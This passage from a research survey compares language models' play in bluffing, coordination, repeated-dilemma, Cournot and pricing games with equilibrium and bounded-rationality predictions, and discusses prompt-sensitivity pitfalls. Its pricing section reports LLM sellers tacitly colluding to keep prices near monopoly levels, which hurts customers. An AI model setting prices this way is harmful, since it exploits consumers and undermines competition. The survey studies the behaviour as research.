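The first release reported 0% for both models under both new wordings because the analysis program could not find the data it needed and counted it as zero. The corrected results show that wording can matter greatly for one model and hardly at all for another. They don't show which feature of the wording mattered, because the versions differed in several ways. Only the original used the word "bluff", with a worked example, and only the new versions displayed the range of allowed claims again each round.

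As noted earlier, in the corrected data each model's own average bluffing rate predicted its other choices at least as well as every equilibrium tested. A constant rate of two thirds did about as well for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, which bluffed 73% and 63% of the time. But the equilibrium also predicts which players bluff, and that prediction was wrong for every model with usable data. A player with a 3 should never bluff, but Claude Haiku bluffed 88% of the time with a 3, compared with 82% with a 2 and 50% with a 1, so the equilibrium does little to explain why its average was close to the equilibrium rate.

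This is good evidence against the calculated equilibrium as a forecast for these models in this game. It is weaker evidence against equilibrium in general, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't claim that their equilibrium is the only one, and they did not separately measure the models' preferences or beliefs. They also tested a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which allows for noisy choice. It predicted most models no better than a coin toss. But its payoff formula still came from the first release and did not match the game the models played, so this result gives little evidence about how well a QRE with the right payoffs would do.

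### Validity records and comprehension checks

The simplest way to guard against invented moves is to store every raw reply beside the recorded action. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move as valid only if the recorded action matches one that can be read from the reply. Excluding invalid moves is better than inventing actions, but it may still bias the results. A model is most likely to run out of tokens when it reasons at length, so the remaining replies may come from the easier decisions. If many replies are missing, the researcher should raise the token limit and run the experiment again.

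A researcher can check whether a model has read the game correctly by asking it, in a separate conversation, what each player would earn from each combination of actions. Wrong answers reveal a misreading, but a model that answers correctly may still not use those payoffs when it chooses an action. Illegal moves can also indicate a misreading. In the bluffing game, DeepSeek V3 claimed less than its own number in 3.2% of its moves, although the prompt forbade this.

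The prompt should also state the horizon, and the program should follow it. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), prompts for several repeated games gave a high probability, such as 99%, that play would continue after each round. The software continued play with a probability of 99%, up to a limit of 500 rounds. Fewer than one game in a hundred would reach that limit, so the stated horizon was almost exactly accurate.

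### Changes of order and wording

Varying the order and labels of the actions shows whether a model is responding to their position or names. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) replaced the labels "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in case models preferred some of the familiar words. Researchers should report the results for each order as well as the average, because the average can hide a preference for the first action, as it did with Gemma 4.

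Rewording the prompt tests whether a result depends on one way of presenting the game. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told models to be strategic and maximize their payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower if this instruction was a bulleted list than if it was plain prose. The same change shifted DeepSeek-V3.2's rate by only about 1 point. A researcher therefore can't show that a wording has no effect on one model by testing it on another.

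Not every effect of wording is an error. Bin Tareaf separates changes of form, such as reordering the actions, from changes of content, such as giving the model a selfish personality. Changes of form had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes of content in 56 of 111. A selfish personality may change a model's objective, and so change the game. An instruction to reason step by step is harder to classify. Bin Tareaf counts it as a change of content, and it reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points, but it leaves the rules and stated payoffs the same, so in game-theoretic terms it changes the player rather than the game.

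### Recall of textbook games

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may give the standard answer without working it out. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tried to prevent this by never naming the game and calling the actions blue and yellow. A model might still recognize the game from its payoffs.

*CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, takes the opposite view. It argues that training data cannot reveal the answers to classic games because each is a whole class of games with many possible payoffs, and behaviour varies within the class. This makes it doubtful that a model has memorized the results for every payoff table, but the model could still have learned to defect in anything that looks like a prisoner's dilemma. *CHBench* also uses randomly generated payoffs in eleven of its fifteen games, which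 makes recall less likely.

Payoffs are most informative when they make the remembered answer wrong. Weibull's bargaining example is a small version of the ultimatum game, in which the proposer can usually offer any share and people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf had models divide 100 points, and added a version in which rejection gives the responder 40 points instead of nothing, so that the responder should reject anything lower. A model that copied the usual human pattern and one that calculated its payoff would both reject an offer of 20 in this version, so only offers between about 30 and 40 can distinguish recall from calculation. The models rarely made such offers to each other, so Bin Tareaf presented them with a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50.

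Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, switched from rejecting to accepting offers at the right point, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits recall of how people behave. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Recall of human play can't explain that, and the model may not have taken the new rule into account. These were small models, and Bin Tareaf had switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, so we can't infer from these results how often the strongest current models rely on recall.

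### Temperature and repeated samples

Temperature can make a model appear to play a mixed strategy. Suppose a model answers with one letter for Heads or another for Tails, and chooses Heads 72% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would choose Heads 87% of the time at 0.5 and only 62% at 2, although the network's scores for the two letters would not change. A researcher who ran the model at only one temperature might mistake an effect of that setting for part of the model's strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested Claude Haiku 4.5 at four temperatures and found bluffing rates between 50% and 65%, with no clear trend. They played only ten games at each setting, too few to separate an effect of temperature from chance.

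A large number of replies can also make a result look more certain than it is. Moves within a repeated game depend on each other because each prompt contains the history of play. In ten games of ten rounds each, if the correlation between any two moves in the same game is 0.5, the 100 moves are only about as informative as 18 independent ones. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole games, and Ye and colleagues treat each run of ten rounds as a single observation.

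Separate conversations avoid this problem, but they still measure only one model with one prompt. Ten thousand replies would give a precise rate for that combination but no information about how the rate varies with the wording. The sample size for a claim about wordings in general is the number of wordings tested, and for a claim about language models in general it is the number of models tested. Even the number of models can overstate the evidence, because related models may share training data and tendencies. For example, seven of Bin Tareaf's twelve models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

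## How language models have played against equilibrium predictions

Researchers have compared language models' play with equilibrium predictions in most of the standard games, and the results depend partly on which equilibrium they chose. A guessing game has only one equilibrium, so a model that departs from it cannot be playing another, but a model in a coordination game may be, because those games have several. In repeated games, researchers often compare play with the equilibrium of a single round, although cooperation may be an equilibrium of the whole game.

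### Guessing games and other games with one equilibrium

In the standard guessing game, used in the newspaper contests described earlier, players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. In the original experiments, people's first guesses clustered near 37. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess about 33. One who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess about 22, and one who expects 22 should guess about 15.

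Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, analysed the guesses of nine models from GPT-4's generation and earlier, including Claude 2 and Llama 2. Their first guesses were between zero and one step down this ladder, or between 50 and 33 on a scale of 100, which is further from equilibrium than people's guesses usually are. When the same models played six rounds and could see up to three earlier rounds, most of them moved towards 0, as people do.

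Later models guess lower. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) in which frontier models guessed around 18, about two and a half steps down, where people guessed 37. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and concluded that a model's size sets how many steps it takes. Equilibrium is a poor forecast of first guesses in every generation, though it is less wrong for more capable models.

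A guess closer to equilibrium can do worse than one further away. The winning number is two-thirds of the average guess, so 18 is too low against people who average 37, where about 25 wins, and too high against copies that also guess 18, where 12 wins. A guess of 18 is right only for a player who expects an average of 27. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for behavioural science, has models play against recorded human guesses, so a model does well by winning rather than by guessing near 0.

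*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The newest models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso reports that models from every developer came close to theory in competitive games. They approximated the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies, and they bid what an item was worth to them in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This is the best strategy in such an auction whatever the others bid.

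The auction result is good evidence that the models know or can work out a dominant strategy. The matching pennies result is weaker evidence, because equilibrium in the ordinary version of the game is 50:50 and Affonso randomized the option labels. A model that always chose the same label could match that split without mixing, much as Gemma 4 did in Foster's experiment. The unequal version is a harder test, and in it Qwen3.8 almost always chose the high-prize action after reasoning in writing.

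### Coordination without communication

Suppose two players each choose one of five options and win a prize only if they choose the same one. Each of the five ways of matching is an equilibrium, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one over another. People often match anyway by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some prompts asked the model just to pick an option, some to guess what a partner would pick, and some to coordinate with the partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

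The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement scores 5 when there are five options. The table shows results for players asked to coordinate. The cultural prompt told the model that it and its partner came from the city in question.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
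| Amsterdam, plain prompt | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, cultural prompt | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain prompt | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, cultural prompt | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

With five options, a score of 2.18 means that two people matched about 44% of the time. The models did about as well or better, but each column pools models from one family, and the same options tend to be salient to models in the same family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

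The individual questions show why. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people trying to match a partner chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which doesn't help them match a partner who sees a different order. When a prompt recommended the option most unlike the others, they chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. In another question, people chose to win money, while models picking the odd one out chose to win nothing. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000 when guessing what a partner would pick, but many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number.

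Both players choosing Florida and both choosing Ontario are equally good equilibria, so neither choice is an error under equilibrium analysis. But the players may fail to coordinate if one finds Florida salient and the other finds Ontario salient. Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people with answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Both had been instructed to coordinate. With the plain prompt, the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones.

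Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate arguments and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. This is to be expected if the payoffs don't single out an option, because more reasoning can then help a player only if it leads to the same cue that the partner will use.

The same paper includes a bargaining game between two players whose interests partly conflict. Each player separately assigns every disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. With five discs there are 1,024 combinations of pure strategies, and the 32 in which the players agree about every disc are all equilibria.

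Aharon and colleagues scored GPT-oss-120B against the recorded choices of students. In the first player's seat, the model earned 29.1 points, compared with 23.8 for students in that seat, and its partners' earnings rose from 27.6 to 31.7. These gains came mostly from proposing divisions that the students also found natural. The model's play helped both sides find an equilibrium more often, but it was not a best response to these students. Claiming every disc would have earned 37.5 points against them and left them with a loss of 11.1.

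### Assigned identities and payoffs

In the environmental games of Manoranjan and Gaikwad, four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each has two actions, which gives 16 possible outcomes. In 41 scenarios, it is an equilibrium for everyone to take the green action but not for everyone to take the polluting or passive one. In another 12, the reverse is true. The researchers varied whether the agents received a description of their character's motives and whether they saw the payoff table, and ran each scenario five times. They tested four small open models: Qwen2.5 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

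When the agents had assigned identities, every model almost always failed to reach equilibrium in the 12 polluting scenarios, even when the payoffs were visible. Removing the identities made no difference unless the payoffs were also visible. With no identities and visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached equilibrium in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%, while Llama and Mistral never reached it. The paper concludes that identity overrides incentives.

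The green scenarios complicate this conclusion. Without an identity or a payoff table, Qwen2.5-32B reached equilibrium in 96.1% of these runs, but adding the table reduced this to 16.6%. If the table had led the model to follow the payoffs, it should have done well in both sets of scenarios. A model that always took the green action would score 100% in one set and zero in the other without using the payoffs, which is close to how Llama behaved. With the table and no identity, Qwen2.5-32B showed roughly the opposite pattern, as if it had switched from one default action to another.

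The published totals also raise the possibility that some payoff tables do not match their labels. In that condition, the models reached an equilibrium in 90% of the 60 runs of polluting scenarios (54) and 16.6% of the 205 runs of other scenarios (34). The paper classes 88.6% of these 88 equilibria, or 78, as polluting. At least 24 of those must have come from the other scenarios, where the polluting outcome is by definition not an equilibrium. The experiment does show that a description of a character can change which actions these models choose, but it gives much weaker evidence that they follow payoffs once the description is gone.

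### Two-player games, once and repeatedly

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models with people and with equilibrium predictions. The human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who played one-shot games against random opponents. In every game, each player received 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. The payoffs for a lone cooperator and a lone defector varied, which produced 121 games, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts.

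The table converts the paper's squared differences into a typical gap between cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| | Gap from people | Gap from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 19 |
| Equilibrium | 31 | – |

Llama therefore predicted people better than equilibrium did, and Qwen was the closest of the three to equilibrium. But part of each gap may come from which equilibrium the benchmark uses. The stag hunts have two equilibria in pure strategies, and the benchmark uses only one of them in each game, depending on the payoffs. A player who chose the other would count as departing from theory, even though that choice may have been a best response.

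How the answers were collected also mattered. When Llama replied with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. The human-like pattern appeared only after Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Qwen to discard replies with logical mistakes. They had also repeatedly reworded the prompt until the replies made sense, so the result depends on this procedure as well as on Llama. Qwen2.5-7B is also one of the models that almost never reached equilibrium in the polluting scenarios when it had an identity, so a model can be close to equilibrium in one setting and far from it in another.

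*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known early study of language models in repeated games. It tested GPT-4, two GPT-3 models, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all long since replaced, so its findings are now mainly of historical interest. The games lasted ten rounds, as the prompt stated. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got nothing.

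GPT-4 never cooperated again after a program defected once, even though the program cooperated in every later round. This fits the equilibrium when the last round is known, which is to defect throughout. Defecting also earned more, since a player who cooperates in the first round and then defects earns 90 against this program, while one who cooperates throughout earns 72. GPT-4 started to cooperate again when it was told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

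In the battle of the sexes, matching on one option paid the two players 10 and 7, matching on the other paid them 7 and 10, and a mismatch paid nothing. GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. It kept choosing its own favourite and matched only half the time, earning 50 points over ten rounds when following the alternation would have earned 85. Each round of taking turns is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so two players who both expect to take turns have no reason to deviate, although Akata and colleagues write that taking turns is not a straightforward equilibrium. GPT-4's mistake was not responding to what the other player was doing. It could predict the alternation, and it coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing.

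The newer models Affonso tested differed far more in how much they cooperated than in how they played competitive games. In the prisoner's dilemma, overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The games again had ten rounds with a stated end, so the usual prediction is defection throughout. Over the ten rounds, three models met or departed from this prediction in different ways.

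| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano's play fits the usual equilibrium. Gemini 3 Pro's does not, but Affonso points out that it resembles a different equilibrium, which David Kreps and colleagues described in 1982. If each player thinks the other might be committed to returning cooperation, both may cooperate for most of the game to protect their reputations, then defect near the end. Gemini's play therefore contradicts equilibrium only if the players are certain of each other's rationality.

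Such uncertainty cannot explain cooperation in the last round, when a reputation has no further use. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the other player got nothing. Cooperating in the last round is a best response only for a player who also values the other's points. It would have to value them at least a quarter as much as its own if it expects defection, and at least two thirds as much if it expects cooperation. Claude may have such preferences, or it may not have thought about the last round. Affonso notes that Claude's written reasoning still mentioned fairness at that point, but says that the design cannot rule out that it didn't think about the last round.

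Cooperation also changed between model generations. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time. OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but size may explain part of that fall, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, put roughly half its probability on cooperation in the one-shot games of Sinishaw and colleagues. A forecast based on an older model from the same developer could therefore be far too high or far too low.

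Teo looked at the end of a game played by four copies of Qwen 2.5. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every player, so a contributor lost 0.6 per token while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each would earn 32 per round instead of 20. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to contribute nothing when the last round is known, but full contribution can also be an equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue.

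People in this game contribute about half their tokens at first and gradually less after that. Qwen models of every size kept their contributions flat or raised them. They contributed more when the prompt described an indefinite horizon than when it described a fixed one, which is the direction theory predicts. But they did not contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo argues that the models retrieve a level of cooperation associated with a type of game rather than working backwards from the last round. The results fit that explanation for these 2024 models, but Gemini 3 Pro suddenly defected in round 10, so the explanation does not hold for all models.

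### Quantities and bids

In a Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tested Google's Gemini Pro on a version in which a firm producing *x* earns *x* × (15 − total output). With two firms, the one-round equilibrium is for each to produce 5 and earn 25. Their joint profit is highest if each produces 3.75 and earns 28.1. But a firm that expects its rival to produce 3.75 does best by producing 5.625, which earns 31.6.

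Both agents started at the equilibrium quantity of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4. The other followed a round or two later, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. The researchers then made the rival produce 5.625 for one round, and the agent raised its own output to 5 in response. When the rival cut back to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. Near the announced end of the game, one agent raised its output to 4.5, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, the best response to 4.5. Gemini thus cooperated and then defected at the end, as it did in Affonso's game.

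The prompt largely determined how the agents played. Agents prompted to maximize their profit for "THIS round only" converged on the one-round equilibrium. Agents prompted only to maximize their total profit over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and their behaviour depended on where they had started. They cooperated when the prompt also made clear that the game was not zero-sum.

In the paper's second game, two agents bid for shares of a resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares for less money and earn 0.9 each. The agents moved to low bids, but their prompt explained the benefit of low bids, recommended bidding well below the Nash equilibrium as a signal, and told them to punish an opponent who took advantage. These runs show that Gemini can carry out a cooperative strategy,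 but they provide little evidence about whether it would have found one on its own.

In groups of more than two, the agents cooperated when they could see each rival's action but behaved erratically when they could see only the total. This result is harder to explain by payoffs of any kind, because a firm's profit in the Cournot game depends only on its own output and the total. The total is therefore enough to choose a best response. Individual actions do help a player judge who has been fair, which suggests that comparisons with particular rivals guided these agents' choices.

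### Prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an influential market experiment in which two agents set prices for competing products over many periods. After every period, each agent saw both prices and the demand for its own product, but not the formula for demand. The instructions were to maximize long-term profit. They did not suggest cooperation, mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was also a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

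The agents quickly reached prices and profits well above those of the one-round (Bertrand–Nash) equilibrium. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that this also holds for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, for sellers with different demand or different pricing algorithms, and when demand is noisy. They found similar results in auctions where the winner pays its own bid.

A small change in the instructions made a large difference to prices and profits. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to prices above the one-round equilibrium, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to what a monopolist selling both products would have earned.

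Fish and colleagues then asked why the agents avoided cutting prices. Agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected their choices, the researchers reset a market to an earlier point, replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about price wars from another session, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice, but this result is evidence that the text did influence the price in this case.

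Prices also followed a pattern of reward and punishment. After a competitor set a low price, an agent tended to set low prices itself for several periods, though the response gradually weakened. This is how firms sustain high prices in an equilibrium of a repeated game, so the experiment refutes the one-round forecast but not equilibrium in general. The experiment does not establish that the agents were in a repeated-game equilibrium, which would require showing that neither seller could have earned more by undercutting, given how the other would have responded. The agents also had to discover demand by trial, so a seller that experimented too little might have kept its price high without knowing that a cut would raise its profit.

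Firms run by language models have also limited competition by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which such firms sold several products in a repeated Cournot game and, without communicating, came to specialize in different ones. Papers from the autumn of 2026 address related problems. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) deals with reducing collusion, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) simulates several market environments. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) considers markets whose sellers use different language models, which is important because competing firms may buy their agents from different developers.

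### Network effects

Some products become more valuable as more people use them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, studied this effect with 50 GPT-5 agents, each of which decided whether to take part in an activity at a given price. Each agent placed a different whole-number value on the activity itself, from 0 to 49, and gained an additional β for every participant. An agent should take part if its own value plus β times the number of participants is at least the price.

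The benchmark was a fulfilled-expectation equilibrium, in which everyone expects the same turnout and that turnout occurs. For prices in the range used here, this turnout is about (50 − price)/(1 − β). There is only one such turnout when β is below 1, so no other equilibrium of this kind could have fitted better. Strong network effects make forecasting harder because they make turnout more sensitive to price. If the price falls by 3, equilibrium turnout rises by 4 when β is 0.25 and by 12 when β is 0.75.

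Liu and colleagues asked each agent how many participants it expected. Without any history, the agents expected too few at low prices and too many at high prices. Their typical error was 6.7 participants with the weak network effect and 14.0 with the strong one. An agent that answered 25 at all six prices would have had a typical error of 17.1, only a little worse than GPT-5's error with the strong effect.

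In other runs, prices changed from round to round and agents could see what had happened in earlier rounds. The table gives the typical error with the shortest and longest histories.

| Path of prices | β = 0.25, short | β = 0.25, long | β = 0.75, short | β = 0.75, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Steadily falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Swinging, ever less | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
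| Swinging, ever more | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

A long history always improved the agents' forecasts, but a short one often made them worse than having no history. The agents may have relied too heavily on the last turnout they saw. In equilibrium, turnout changed by 10 from one round to the next when prices moved steadily, and by as much as 50 when prices swung. History is irrelevant in the equilibrium model because each agent can calculate turnout from the current price. But history affected these agents' forecasts, so the same price could lead them to quite different expectations, depending on the prices that came before it.

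These errors in stated forecasts exaggerate the errors in behaviour. If the equilibrium turnout were 30 and every agent expected only 20, turnout would still reach 27 with the weak network effect, because most agents would join or stay out whatever they expected. With the strong effect, it would reach only 22. If the price then stayed the same and agents expected the previous turnout to repeat, turnout would approach equilibrium in both cases, but much more slowly with the strong effect. Equilibrium may therefore predict turnout well in a stable market with weak network effects, even if it describes the agents' beliefs poorly.

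### Which departures recur and which ones pay

Some departures from equilibrium appear across different kinds of models. In the guessing game, both 2023 models and later frontier models made first guesses above zero. Many models, including Claude, Gemini and the Qwen 2.5 family, also cooperate more in repeated games than the one-round equilibrium predicts, and so do the pricing agents. The length of the game affects play in the direction theory predicts, at least when the prompt draws attention to it.

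Other results depend on the model or the prompt. Gemini defects in the last round, Claude Opus often does not, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperates. Adding a line about long-term profit to the prompt raises prices, assigning an agent an identity changes which action it chooses, and the order of a list can determine which option a model predicts its partner will choose. The payoffs and the number of rounds are enough to predict some of the recurring departures from equilibrium, but predicting the rest requires testing the particular model and prompt.

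Whether a departure from equilibrium is a failure depends partly on how it affected the player's payoff. The figures below follow from the payoffs in each experiment.

| Behaviour | Alternative | Effect on the player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 insists on its favourite against a partner who alternates | Follow the alternation | Earns 50 instead of 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in the last round | Defect | Loses 1 or 2 points |
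| GPT-oss-120B shares discs with students | Claim every disc | Earns 29.1 instead of 37.5 |
| Two players cooperate for nine rounds, then both defect | Both defect for ten rounds | Each earns 28 instead of 10 |
| Two Cournot firms each produce 3.75 | Both produce 5 | Each earns 28.1 instead of 25 per round |

In the first three rows, one player could have earned more by changing its own behaviour while the other player's choices stayed the same. In the second and third rows, its behaviour benefited the other player and may reflect concern for that player. In the last two rows, both players departed from the one-round equilibrium together and both gained, though neither could have gained by departing alone.

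A developer who tests an agent against opponents that play the one-round equilibrium will therefore never see the agent gain by departing from it, and may conclude that cooperation is an error. But the same agent could earn more than the equilibrium payoff against others that also cooperate. In the pricing experiments, however, the sellers' extra profit came at the expense of customers, whose losses are not counted in either seller's payoff.

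## Models of noisy choice and limited reasoning

When a language model departs from equilibrium, we still need a way to predict what it will do. Economists have the same problem with people, and since the 1990s they have built models that relax only some parts of equilibrium. Nash equilibrium assumes that players maximize their expected payoffs exactly and have correct beliefs about how others will play. Each of the other models in this table drops at least one of these assumptions.

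| Model | Exact maximizing? | Correct beliefs? | Main parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Yes | Yes | None |
| Logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE) | No | Yes | Precision λ |
| Level-k | Yes | No | Share of players at each level |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Yes | No | Average level τ |
| Quantal level-k | No | No | Shares and precisions |

### Logit quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The logit version gives action *a* the probability

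P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff from *a* and the sum runs over all of the player's actions *b*. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. Beliefs are still correct, because each player calculates U from the probabilities with which the others really choose, mistakes included.

In the unequal game of matching pennies, let *p* be Row's probability of Heads and *q* Column's. Heads earns Row 5*q* − 1 more than Tails on average, and earns Column 1 − 2*p* more. A QRE is therefore a pair of probabilities that satisfies both of these equations:

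p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(5q − 1)))

q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

At λ = 1 the solution is about 0.72 for Row and 0.39 for Column. Against a Column player who chooses Heads 39% of the time, Heads earns Row about 0.95 more than Tails. Since exp(0.95) is about 2.6, Row chooses Heads 2.6 times as often as Tails, which is 72% of the time. Other values of λ give these rates:

| λ | Row plays Heads | Column plays Heads |
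|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 2 | 72% | 29% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| Without limit | 50% | 20% |

As both players' choices become more precise, Row's rate of playing Heads rises to a peak of about 73% and then falls. With a little precision, Row favours Heads because of its large prize. With more, Column responds by playing Tails more often, which takes away Row's reason to prefer Heads. QRE also explains why human Row players choose Heads more often when its prize is larger, which Nash equilibrium does not. At λ = 1, Row plays Heads 50% of the time if the prize is 1, 72% if it is 4 and 89% if it is 9.

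### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

In a level-k model, players choose best responses to beliefs that may be wrong. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent and usually chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) uses a version with levels 0 to 2, in which players above level 0 sometimes choose a wrong action by accident.

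A level-1 Row player expects Column to toss a coin, so this player always picks Heads, the best response. A level-1 Column player who expects Row to toss a coin is indifferent, and the model breaks such ties at random. Higher levels of reasoning do not lead to the equilibrium in this game. Row plays Heads at levels 1 and 2, Tails at 3 and 4, and Heads again at 5 and 6.

In a cognitive hierarchy, players at level *k* choose a best response to a mixture of all lower levels, weighted by how common each level is. The usual version assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so a fraction e^(−τ)τ^k/k! of players are at level *k*. In the running example, if τ is at most about 2, every Row player above level 0 picks Heads and every Column player above level 1 picks Tails. Row's rate of Heads is then 1 − e^(−τ)/2 and Column's is e^(−τ)(1 + τ)/2. At τ = 1.5, a value that the model's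 inventors recommended for people, these rates are 89% and 28%. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate from human data is lower, between 0.51 and 0.59. At τ = 0.55, the rates are 71% and 45%.

Several models can therefore explain a Row player who chooses Heads 72% of the time, but they disagree about Column:

| Explanation of Row's 72% | Column plays Heads |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium in which Column values Row's earnings at a weight of 0.17 | 20% |
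| QRE with λ = 1.97 | 30% |
| QRE with λ = 0.97 | 40% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with τ = 0.58 | 44% |
| Level-k with 56% of players at level 0 and 44% at level 1 | 50% |

A hundred choices by Column would usually be enough to tell 20% from 44%, but not 40% from 44%. Changing Row's prize would test the models further, because the last two predict the same rate for Row at any prize above 1, while QRE predicts that the rate rises with the prize.

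Foster's experiment on this game gives some evidence for level 1. At the largest prize, all six models chose the high-prize action as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies after written reasoning. Level 1 predicts 100%, while a QRE in which both players have the same λ never predicts more than about 85% with those payoffs. At the smallest prize, where a level-1 Row player is indifferent, the models nearly always took whichever action the prompt listed first. As Column, Nemotron, an open-weight model, chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of replies, as a level-1 player would if it broke ties by listing order.

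The models' written reasoning, however, was not level-1. Foster read a sample of replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and in each one the model calculated the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be tossing a coin in equilibrium, added "But since I have to pick one", and chose the high prize. A level fitted to a model's choices describes those choices but may be a poor guide to how many steps of reasoning the model carried out.

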